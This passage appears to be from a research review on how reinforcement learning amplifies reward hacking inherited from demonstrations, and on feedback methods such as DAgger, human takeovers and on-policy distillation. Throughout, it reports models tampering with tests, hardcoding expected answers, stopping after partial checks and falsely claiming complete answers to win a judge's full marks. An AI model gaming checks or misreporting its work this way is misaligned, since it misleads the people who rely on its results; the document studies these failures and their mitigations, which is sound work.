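Reinforcement learning can amplify cheating even when it starts out rare. If a model cheats on 1.2% of attempts, about 9% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts contain a cheat. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group, so a cheat gains the most when the other seven attempts fail and nothing when they all succeed honestly. Cheating should therefore take hold on hard puzzles first. It can then spread through the shared weights to easy puzzles, where it has no advantage.

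### How much contamination it takes

To see whether the resistant models had simply seen too few cheats, the researchers built data sets of exactly 2,000 solutions and replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the honest ones with cheats. They tested three small models. The table shows the approximate cheating rate each one reached during GRPO, in per cent:

| Model | 5% contamination | 10% and 20% contamination |
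|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40 | 45–52 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19 | 45–52 |

More contamination generally made cheating start earlier, even in the Llama model, where the final rate was the same.

Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of cheats matters, in contrast to work by Souly and colleagues, in which a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough whatever the size of the data set. The fixed-size test can't separate the two effects, because the number of cheats rises with the share, from 100 to 200 to 400. The results for Llama-3.2-3B are more informative. It cheated less than 20% of the time after training on about 187 cheats among 15,599 solutions, but 80% of the time after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. Fewer cheats led to more cheating when they made up a larger share of the data, although the larger data set also contained far more honest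 solutions to learn from.

Imitating honest solutions may itself protect a model from learning to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles after training on reward alone, but on only 19% after imitating a data set with 5% cheats. The researchers didn't design the experiments for this comparison, and they didn't test a version with 2,000 clean solutions. Still, the result suggests that slightly contaminated demonstrations can be better than none for a model that would discover cheating on its own.

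### Cheating on other coding tasks

The researchers next gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and from a harder LeetCode collection. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. A language model checked each solution that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as copying the expected answers into the code instead of computing them.

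On HumanEval, the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 3% before any training to 38% after imitation and GRPO. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after imitation and reached 17% after GRPO, so in this model the demonstrations' effect on other tasks appeared only once reward had amplified it. On LeetCode, the three models ended at 14%, 10% and 10%.

These cheats were different from the ones in the number puzzles, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a single trick. However, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had learned to cheat without demonstrations, so its transfer can't be attributed to the teacher. The rates also cover only solutions that passed the visible tests. If training makes a model worse at honest programming, fewer honest solutions pass, and the share of cheats rises even if their number doesn't. The judge's agreement with human raters was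 moderate to substantial, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) between 0.60 and 0.81.

### Why the easier feature wins

Training tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn among the things that earn reward. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested this in GPT-2, an early language model. They used PPO to reward the model for writing a positive continuation of a film review if the prompt had a target feature, and a negative one if it did not. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10. The same prompts also had a spurious feature, the word "review" before the rating, which did not affect the reward.

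If the two features always occur together, the model can earn full reward by following either. To predict which it would follow, the researchers measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each one. They trained a classifier to recognise the feature and calculated its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the classifier and the correct labels. An easily detected feature needs few bits. The higher the ratio

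$$\frac{\text{MDL}(\text{spurious})}{\text{MDL}(\text{target})},$$

the easier the target is by comparison, and the more reward the model earned on prompts that contained only one of the two features.

Counterexamples helped, but harder tasks required more of them. The model learned to ignore the spurious feature when it appeared alone in 1% of training prompts for a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the rating task, and 50% for a task that required counting spaces. In the space-counting task, the model learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, so it no longer followed the spurious feature but hadn't learned the correct one.

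*Countdown-Code* fits this pattern if imitation makes cheating easy to produce. The comparison is an analogy, because Cruz and colleagues studied features of the prompt rather than whole strategies, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in agents that can search the web or run Python. They trained an agent with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, attaching an irrelevant tag to the factual questions. When they later put a tag resembling a web index entry on grade-school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was about the same either way, so rewarding correct answers did little to discourage the searches.

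The shortcut appeared only for web search, which the agent had learned to use well. Attaching tags that suggested programming to the mathematics problems had little effect, and the agent had also made almost no progress on those problems. Attaching the same tags to the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The agent therefore seems to have needed both a tool it could use well and a tag whose meaning already suggested that tool.

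Adding more training problems doesn't help if the shortcut works on all of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, write this condition as

$$R\perp C\mid S,$$

which means that once the shortcut $S$ is known, the proper reasoning $C$ provides no further information about the reward $R$. They show that the error of a model that relies on the shortcut is then at least

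$$(1-\eta)\,\delta$$

on new kinds of problem, where $\eta$ is the share of problem types on which the shortcut agrees with proper reasoning and $\delta$ is the minimum loss on the rest. If the shortcut works for 80% of types and costs at least 0.5 on the others, the error is at least 0.1. The size of the data set doesn't appear in the formula, so a million more problems of the same types leave the bound unchanged. The theorem assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn and that the model has adopted it, so it explains why the problem persists but can't predict when it will arise.

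### Broader demonstrations, less hacking

A model that can solve a task honestly has less to gain from cheating. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this idea in terminal agents, which operate a computer by typing commands. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on either a narrow set of about 13,600 demonstrations, mainly from two sources, or a diverse set of about 78,000 that covered many more skills.

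They then trained both versions by reinforcement learning on tasks with unreliable checks. In some runs, the reward also gave credit for partial success:

$$r=0.5\times(\text{share of checks passed})+0.5\times(\text{1 if all pass, otherwise 0}).$$

An agent that passes six of ten checks and stops earns a reward of 0.3. If it almost never completes a task, these partial rewards are nearly all it has to learn from.

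The agent trained on narrow demonstrations improved on the training tasks but got worse on outside benchmarks. Its responses became shorter, and when Yao and colleagues read its runs, they found that it often satisfied some of the checks and then declared the task finished. The agent trained on diverse demonstrations improved on the outside benchmarks under the same reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that broad skills made the agent less likely to take shortcuts because it could do more of the work properly.

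This evidence is promising but indirect. The researchers inferred the hacking from falling scores, shorter responses and recorded runs, and they give no cheating rate like the one for the number puzzles. The diverse set was also almost six times as large as the narrow one, so volume could explain some of the difference. In a separate experiment on better tasks, they cut the diverse set to the size of the narrow one. The two agents performed about equally after imitation, but the one trained on diverse demonstrations did clearly better after reinforcement learning. This suggests that diversity improves performance, but the experiment didn't test whether diversity alone reduces hacking.

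The result is compatible with the web-search experiment because the two agents had improved at different things. The web-search agent had become good at using the tool that the misleading tag suggested, which enabled the shortcut, while the terminal agent had become better at the intended task.

### Cheating without a teacher

Models can also learn to cheat without any demonstrations. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) describes a coding task in which a solution can interfere with its own tests. At first, Qwen3-4B did this or tried to in 0.09% of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO with no imitation stage, it cheated on about 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it answered correctly but also tried to cheat. The same training with the loophole closed left cheating at about 0%.

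GRPO generated 256 responses per step, so even at the starting rate of 0.09%, a cheat or attempted cheat would appear about once every four steps. The model usually discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 steps, by which time it would have produced about 20 such responses. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* also induced hacking outside coding, using a medical conversation task that partly rewarded Qwen3-4B for sycophancy.

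Other models and tasks are less prone to this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. One possible reason is that Qwen3-4B could use the same loophole on every problem, whereas EleutherAI's models had to generalise across many loopholes. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of cheating, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits much more readily than Qwen3 models did.

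A comparison of two DeepSeek models supports the same conclusion. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents carry out multi-step computing tasks that they can complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT, cheated in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but relied mainly on SFT, cheated in 0.6%. Thaman treats the comparison as observational because the rest of the models' later training also differed, so it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the gap. It does show that a model trained without SFT can still cheat.

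A model can also acquire a bias towards cheating from text that contains no worked solutions. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports that training on documents that only discuss a model's tendency to cheat can raise or lower that tendency. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. During later reinforcement learning, this model learned to cheat faster and more reliably than the original, and it was cheating in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps. The documents also contained facts about the exploits, so the separate effects of the approval and the facts remain unclear.

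### Cleaning the demonstrations

Removing cheats from the demonstrations makes a learner less likely to try cheating, but leaves the loophole in the reward open. Fixing the reward removes the incentive, whatever the learner has inherited. Khalifa and colleagues compared one repair to the data with several changes to reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5-7B, their most susceptible model:

| Change | What it requires | Cheating | Honest success |
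|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cheats before imitation | A reliable check of each solution, once | Near zero | About 78% |
| Reduce the reward for detected cheating | A detector throughout GRPO | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving |
| Mild instruction not to tamper | Only the instruction | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict instruction not to tamper | Only the instruction | Below 20% | Falls to zero |
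| Permit the cheat during training, then remove the permission | Knowledge of the loophole | Near zero once the permission is gone | Falls early, then partly recovers |

Removing the cheats from the demonstrations worked best, and it only has to be done once. But it requires a check that the teacher's cheats cannot pass, and if such a check were always available, the trainer could also use it as the reward. Removal is most practical when the trainer has the resources to check a fixed set of demonstrations but not every response during GRPO.

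Even a perfect outcome filter may leave traces of cheating in the demonstrations. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that each included one incorrect test. When the prompt encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept 146 honest solutions, removed the encouragement from their prompts and trained the model on these edited examples. It then cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. When they left the encouragement in the training prompts, cheating fell.

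The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest answers. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The same data also increased cheating in GPT-4o, but reduced it in two GPT-4.1 models that already cheated often. The prompt was deliberately suggestive, and the researchers say this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain cheating in today's leading models. Still, a trainer who gets demonstrations by pressing the teacher to succeed should check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

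### Repairing the reward

The penalty in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment reduced the reward for a detected cheat from 1 to $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $h$, cheating still earns more on average whenever

$$1-p>h.$$

With the smallest penalty, trying to solve a puzzle honestly earns more reward on average than cheating only if the model solves that puzzle more than 75% of the time. With the largest penalty, that threshold falls to 25%. This may explain why larger penalties reduced cheating more. The largest penalty also cut Qwen2.5-7B's cheating on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

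Detecting cheats was easy in the number puzzles, because every cheat required changing something the model should have left alone. *Steering RL Training* tested detectors of varying accuracy. A penalty based on perfect detection kept cheating at about 0%, and the model became better at coding than when it trained without the loophole. With a 90% accurate detector, the average cheating rate rose to 15%, because one run learned to cheat. A language-model judge with about 50% accuracy still gave some protection, but it penalised many honest solutions, and the model learned less. Leaving detected cheats out of training was less effective than penalising them. Even with perfect detection, 0.9% of responses were cheats, because the model could still earn reward for correct answers that included an attempt to cheat.

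Permitting the cheat during training, known as inoculation prompting, had mixed results. It nearly eliminated cheating in the number puzzles once the permission was removed, but in *Steering RL Training* some runs still cheated almost all the time. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models still learned to cheat, but the permission largely prevented them from behaving worse in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny also trained models on documents approving of reward hacking, and these models behaved worse than those given no protection.

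*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses a training method, PPR, that does not rely on detecting cheats. PPR suppressed cheating on coding tasks while preserving the gain in accuracy. Without it, the model cheated in 49.8% of cases under one prompt. The paper suggests that PPR works by making the model less likely to try a cheat, so reward reinforces cheating less often. PPR may therefore work less well on a model that has already learned to cheat from demonstrations.

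Closing the loophole is more dependable where possible. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes such as restricting access to files the agent didn't need cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without reducing success. These changes altered the test environment and not the agents' training, so they removed opportunities to cheat but not the inclination. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

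Yao and colleagues reviewed about 15,000 terminal tasks for training and found at least one quality problem in more than 60% of them, including weak checks and instructions that didn't match the checks. They kept about 3,500. Models trained on this smaller set gained, on average, 106% more on one benchmark and 30% more on another than models trained on the full collection. Better checks, which made the tasks harder to exploit, are probably part of the reason, but the researchers also removed tasks that a much stronger model couldn't solve in two attempts, so the remaining tasks were easier to complete honestly.

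## How feedback from the task corrects inherited errors

Closing a loophole makes the reward more accurate, but an accurate reward alone may not show a learner which action to change. For example, an agent that follows the printed grid-world program can get stuck turning back and forth in front of an obstacle until time runs out. A learner that copies this habit earns 0, the same as for any other failure.

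More useful feedback would have three properties. It would be grounded, meaning that it depends on what the agent's actions did in the task and not on a model's expectation. It would be on-policy, meaning that it covers situations the learner itself reaches, such as the square in front of the obstacle. It would also be localised, meaning that it identifies the faulty step, which here is the turn back towards the obstacle. The usual sources of feedback have these properties to different degrees:

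| Source | Grounded? | On-policy? | Localised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Yes, if the check is sound | Yes | No |
| Human correction | Yes, as far as the person can see | Yes | Roughly, and often a little late |
| Execution error | Yes | Yes, in the learner's own runs | It marks where the run broke, which may be after the mistake |
| Step-level check | Yes with a simulator, no with a model's prediction | Yes, in the learner's own runs | Yes |
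| Teacher feedback | Only through what the teacher can read of the run | Only if the teacher responds to the learner's runs | Yes, if it covers each step or token |

### Labelling the learner's own situations

Ordinary demonstrations are not on-policy, because they show only the situations that the teacher got into. The classic remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It repeats four steps:

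1. The learner acts in the task. In early rounds, the expert may choose some of the actions.
2. The expert labels every situation in the run with the action it would have taken there, whatever the learner did.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones in a single data set.
4. The learner trains on the combined data by imitation.

The argument for DAgger depends on how fast an imitator's mistakes build up. Suppose the penalty for each step is at most 1, and the imitator departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations that the expert visits. Over $T$ steps it makes about $\epsilon T$ mistakes. Each mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it can keep failing for up to $T$ steps, so the total extra penalty can be as high as $\epsilon T^2$, which is 2.5 when $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=50$.

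If the error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations that the learner reaches itself, the limit becomes

$$uT\epsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the favourable case of $u=1$, the limit is 0.05.

These figures leave out constants and describe worst cases. If an imitator's first mistake made every later step fail, the average cost would be about 1.25, and the full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant that could easily exceed 0.05. The two error rates may also differ, since the situations the learner reaches on its own are messier and may be harder to learn.

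The favourable case requires recoverable mistakes. In the grid world, a wrong turn adds about two steps, because the expert can turn back. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, an agent that pushes a box into a corner can never get it out. $u$ can then be as large as the whole episode, and the limit returns to 2.5.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable, even for plain imitation. With the logarithmic loss, which SFT also uses, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with the length of the task, provided the expert always takes the same action in a given situation and the learner uses one set of weights throughout. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for labels during training can't improve on this.

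Foster and colleagues' main results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Kadkol and Wong's learner can't, because it sees only a small patch of the grid, while the program that teaches it reads the whole grid. Foster and colleagues also accept that interactive labelling often helps in practice, and suggest that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

A more serious limitation here is that DAgger's labels come from the expert. If the expert is a language model's program that tries the door before fetching the key, its labels will repeat that mistake in every new situation where the door is in view and the key is not. DAgger therefore corrects the learner's errors in copying the expert, but not the expert's own errors.

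### Teachers for coding agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to agents that fix bugs in real software projects. A 30-billion-parameter coding model taught two smaller Qwen3 models. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted, and the teacher's share shrank as training went on. The teacher labelled every turn in either case. The table shows the percentage of 466 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified that each student solved:

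| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Outcome reward alone (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger | 27.3 | 29.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every action and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on text the student wrote. A weak student's runs tend to fail early, so much of the teacher's feedback is about situations the student can no longer recover from. DAgger avoids this by letting the teacher step in to rescue some runs. After 3,000 training examples, the 4B student solved 20% of a 100-problem subset with DAgger and 13% with distillation.

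Li and colleagues found further support for on-policy labels when they tracked how far the student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10.

The comparison with GRPO is less fair. GRPO used 293 problems, while the other methods had 2,338, and it started from the untrained student, without a warm start. The comparison still shows how little an outcome reward may achieve when successes are rare.

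The same study gives an idea of how many mistakes an error message can catch. A language model sorted the failures of the DAgger-trained 4B student by main cause. Among the patches that the student submitted but that did not work, 16% had a syntax or runtime error, which an error message can describe precisely. The rest ran but changed the wrong file or contained a wrong solution, so an error message would not help correct them.

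The teacher in this experiment reads the real output of the student's commands, so its labels are partly grounded. However, every label counts equally in training, whether or not the run ends in a working fix. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, add a check on the outcome. Their student starts each run, and an expert takes over at a random turn and finishes it. Unit tests then check the result, and the student trains only on the expert's turns from runs that pass.

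In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert found and fixed it. A 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified at first, 36.0% after training on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations, and 40.0% after training on about the same number of demonstrations, including 961 such corrections. The tests ground the corrections in the task, but the expert takes over at a random turn, so the data show how to recover from a mistake without marking where it happened.

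These runs also become outdated, because the student soon stops making the mistakes they begin with. *LLM4Cov* (2026), which trains agents to write testbenches, divides training into stages and collects new runs from the current student at each one.

### Taking over from a robot

A person watching a robot can provide feedback with all three properties. The original DAgger would require that person to label every situation. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes a later version, HG-DAgger, in which the person only has to take control when the robot is doing something unsafe. A more recent system, HIL-SERL, combines such takeovers with reinforcement learning. The robot starts from demonstrations, practises on the real task while an operator corrects it, and learns from both the corrections and the reward. The reward lets it keep improving beyond what the operator showed it.

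The main drawback of human correction is the labour it takes. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to detect when a robot's exploration is not making progress and steer it back towards promising situations. Compared with the best existing methods, it raised the average success rate by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57%. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also counts the steps a person controls, which measures effort better than the number of takeovers because one takeover can last a second or a minute. IntervenGen, described in the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), also saves labour by generating many artificial corrections from a few human ones.

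An operator's takeover also gives only a rough indication of where the robot made its mistake. Suppose a robot misses a hole with a peg, the operator guides the peg in, and the episode earns full reward. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that existing methods treat all the steps of such an episode alike. The miss can then receive credit for a success that depended on the operator's correction.

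Human corrections can also be poor. *ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality because these robots are hard to operate remotely. It cites work on robot hands in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump and the robot perform worse afterwards.

*Res-HIL* (2026) freezes the policy that the robot learned by imitation and trains a second policy to adjust the first one's actions. When an operator takes over from the robot, the operator's actions serve as examples for the second policy, and the timing of the takeover affects the reward. Freezing the first policy preserves what the robot already does well, but it also preserves the inherited errors, so the second policy has to cancel them every time they occur.

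### Correcting the first invalid step

When a simulator encodes the rules of a task, software can find the faulty step in a plan without a person's help. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, used this kind of automatic checking to improve a language model's plans without changing its weights. In their simplest test, DeepSeek V3 had to plan a route between two rooms on an eight-by-eight grid. The prompt described a few subroutines, such as one that lists the possible moves from a square, but left out their code. As it planned, the model had to write down what each subroutine would return, which made every step easy to check.

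The correction then works as follows:

1. A simulator follows the plan to its first impossible move, such as a step through a wall.
2. It works out which moves were possible from that square.
3. Software adds the square and its possible moves to the prompt as an example.

The simulator ignores everything after the first impossible move, since the agent could never have reached the situations that follow it. On some tasks, it also corrects the first move that is possible but wasteful.

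After 60 training problems, 89% of the model's plans for new problems were valid (they broke no rules), and all of these reached the goal. The same prompt format without corrections produced 40% valid plans. The best baseline, a majority vote over five sampled answers, produced 59%, and only 45% of its plans reached the goal. The 89% result took about 2,000 characters of corrections. Prompts with 20,000 characters of complete solutions to similar problems led to success only 9% of the time, perhaps because a finished route doesn't show which other moves the walls blocked.

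The model's weights stay the same, so it would presumably make its old mistakes again if the examples were removed from the prompt. But the corrections can transfer to other models, as a prompt built from DeepSeek V3's mistakes also helped Claude models.

The quality of the corrections matters a good deal. On a ten-by-ten maze with Claude Haiku 4.5, accurate corrections gave 57% valid plans, and randomly corrupting half of them lowered this to 36%. When a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the corrections, 35% of plans were valid, even though a simulator located each error and Sonnet only had to write what should have happened instead.

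Locating an error may be harder for a language model than correcting it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, trained a small network on past runs to judge an agent's next action before the agent takes it. It was right between 62% and 93% of the time, depending on the task and the agent. General language models given no examples were right less than half the time. Despite the network's mistakes, its warnings raised the agents' pass rate by 14.69% on average. The warnings point out a likely error and leave the agent to choose another action, so a false alarm should do less harm than a wrong instruction.

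Checking one step at a time can't guarantee a good plan. On the maze, 40% of the plans from DeepSeek V3 with corrections and a picture of the grid were valid, but only 21% reached the goal. In Sokoban with one box, the figures were 46% and 20%. A correction can list the pushes the rules allow, but it doesn't show when one of them will make the puzzle unsolvable three moves later.

### On-policy distillation before reinforcement learning

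For open-ended questions about health or science, there is no simulator to consult. Trainers often use a rubric instead, which is a list of criteria with points attached, and a language model acts as judge. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, studied how best to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on such a reward, which is

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

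Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. One question is how the pH of water depends on temperature. Its rubric gives 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for explaining that ionisation absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with its temperature. If these were the only criteria, an answer that met the first two would score 19/23, or 0.83. Some rubrics also have negative points for harmful content.

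This reward arrives once per response, so it doesn't identify the sentence that won or lost the points. Wang and colleagues therefore begin with on-policy distillation. The student writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ without seeing the rubric. A larger teacher, which does see the rubric $\rho$, reads the same text and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training reduces the gap between the two:

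$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,\rho,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

In practice, the calculation covers only the teacher's 256 most likely tokens at each position. The feedback is on-policy, because the student wrote the text, and it applies to every token in that text. If the teacher assigns similar probabilities to two continuations, the student learns to give weight to both, whereas a written solution contains only one. In the second stage, GRPO trains the student on the rubric score.

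The main comparison was with SFT on answers that the same teacher had written with the rubric in view, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The students were two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model. For the final scores, GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 500 held-out prompts per benchmark, under instructions to ignore unsupported claims:

| Training | HealthBench: Qwen 3B / Qwen 7B / Llama 8B | ResearchQA: Qwen 3B / 7B | RubricHub Science: Qwen 3B / 7B |
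|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.567 / 0.583 / 0.602 | 0.667 / 0.672 | 0.620 / 0.651 |
| SFT only | 0.527 / 0.513 / 0.471 | 0.540 / 0.598 | 0.606 / 0.682 |
| Distillation only | 0.495 / 0.582 / 0.501 | 0.594 / 0.614 | 0.642 / 0.705 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.612 / 0.607 / 0.526 | 0.743 / 0.721 | 0.682 / 0.815 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 0.632 / 0.673 / 0.634 | 0.776 / 0.797 | 0.735 / 0.829 |

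Distillation followed by reinforcement learning performed best in all seven comparisons. Its lead over the SFT version ranged from 0.014 to 0.108. The Llama model did worse with SFT first than with no preparation.

Scores before reinforcement learning were again a poor predictor of scores after it. On HealthBench, the 3B model scored lower after distillation than after SFT, but the distilled version scored higher once both had gone through reinforcement learning. Longer SFT, but not longer distillation, also lowered the final HealthBench scores of the 7B and Llama models, much as overtraining did in the plasticity experiments.

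The distilled students had higher entropy than the SFT students, which might have helped them explore. To test this, the researchers sampled more varied answers from the teacher for SFT. This raised the student's entropy, but its reward after 200 steps of reinforcement learning was 0.709, compared with 0.711 without the added variety and 0.776 for the distilled student. Choosing the teacher's highest-scoring answers for SFT made no lasting difference either. Varied output alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the distilled student's advantage, although even the more varied SFT student had lower entropy than the distilled one.

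### High scores for claiming to have answered

The models differed most strikingly in how they earned their reward on RubricHub Science. During reinforcement learning, the SFT-started model increasingly wrote that its answer was complete and correct without supplying the content. When a prompt asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it wrote that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave this response full marks. The distilled model wrote out formulas for the same prompt and scored 0.648.

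Wang and colleagues searched the responses for such claims and had the same judge regrade the ones they found. This time they told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. After 600 steps, the results were:

| | SFT start | Distillation start |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Original average score | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after stricter grading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

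By then, the original judge also gave little useful feedback. In 41.2% of the groups of eight responses from the SFT-started model, all eight received full marks, so GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from.

The habit may have come from the teacher's prompt for writing the SFT answers, which included instructions to maximise the rubric score but not mention the rubric. The researchers suspect that some of these answers claimed compliance, and that the student copied the claims and the reward then amplified them, as happened with the cheats in *Countdown-Code*. The evidence here is weaker because nobody repeated the training with the claims removed from the demonstrations.

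A second run weakens the idea that this instruction was the only cause. Its teacher was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, and the instructions didn't mention maximising the score. The SFT-started model then learned a different trick, writing an outline of what an answer should contain. Its response to a question about why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting included instructions to provide an example and discuss performance, and scored 30 out of 30. After 896 steps, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its responses as outlines, and stricter grading cut its average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The distilled model's scores again changed little.

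The 0.404 calls for caution because only flagged responses were regraded, so any trick that the search missed kept its original score in both models. In the benchmark table, the SFT-started 7B model also scores 0.815 on the same kind of question under strict grading, almost level with the distilled model. That figure comes from a different judge and held-out prompts, and perhaps from an earlier point in training. The score did collapse on the responses that the researchers examined, but this doesn't hold for every SFT-started model in the study.

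A judge with a rubric is only partly grounded. It reads what the model wrote, which is better than predicting the answer's quality in advance, but the score still depends on whether another model rates the text as convincing, and no experiment or calculation confirms the physics. Requiring quotations helps a little because a program can check that the quoted words exist. In the first run, the stricter instructions caused most of the drop, lowering the average score to 0.422, and the quotation checks lowered it by only another 0.018. Even the honest scores need some caution. The 3B and 7B students outscored GPT-5 on RubricHub Science with longer answers, probably more because they had learned what rubrics reward than because of their scientific knowledge.

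### Reaching a solvable state and finishing from it

An outcome reward doesn't identify the faulty step, but it can still remove inherited faults. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, examined which faults it removed by swapping models partway through a task. They took an SFT version and a reinforcement-learned version of the same kind of agent. One version, the "reacher", starts the task. If it gets to a state exactly two actions from success, the software copies that state and lets each version try to finish from it. The success rate is then a product:

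$$\text{success}=\text{share of runs that reach such a state}\times\text{share finished from there}.$$

On ALFWorld household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the SFT agent reached a solvable state in 13.3% of runs and the reinforcement-learned agent in 82.5%. Starting from identical copies of the 115 states that either agent had reached, the SFT agent finished the task in 56.5% of cases and the reinforcement-learned agent in 95.7%. The reinforcement-learned agent succeeded from every state where the SFT agent did, and from 45 more.

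Combining the versions shows which weakness cost more. The table gives the success rate in per cent:

| Starts the task | SFT agent finishes | Reinforcement-learned agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT agent | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| Reinforcement-learned agent | 48.3 | 79.2 |

Replacing only the finisher helps little because the SFT agent rarely gets close. When it failed to get close, it was nearly always stuck in a loop, repeating actions that changed nothing, and extra time didn't help. The agent trained with reinforcement learning reached more solvable states in eight actions than the SFT agent did in 48. Looping was also common in the language model's grid-world programs. In this task, it had largely disappeared after reinforcement learning.

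The finishing test is strict because the agent gets exactly two actions. In one case, the SFT agent was holding a pencil and failed because it used the first action to look around. The agent might have finished more often with a few spare actions. The ALFWorld results also cover only 30 tasks, each run four times per agent.

A travel-planning test used agents of three sizes from another training pipeline. Because the software couldn't measure the distance to success in this test, the second agent took over just before the first agent's final response. With the 1.5-billion-parameter models, starting with the SFT agent and finishing with the reinforcement-learned one scored 14.4%, against 7.8% for the reverse order. With the 7-billion-parameter models, the reverse order did better, at 38.9% against 29.4%. How much each ability matters evidently depends on the task and the model.

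### Where feedback fails to correct

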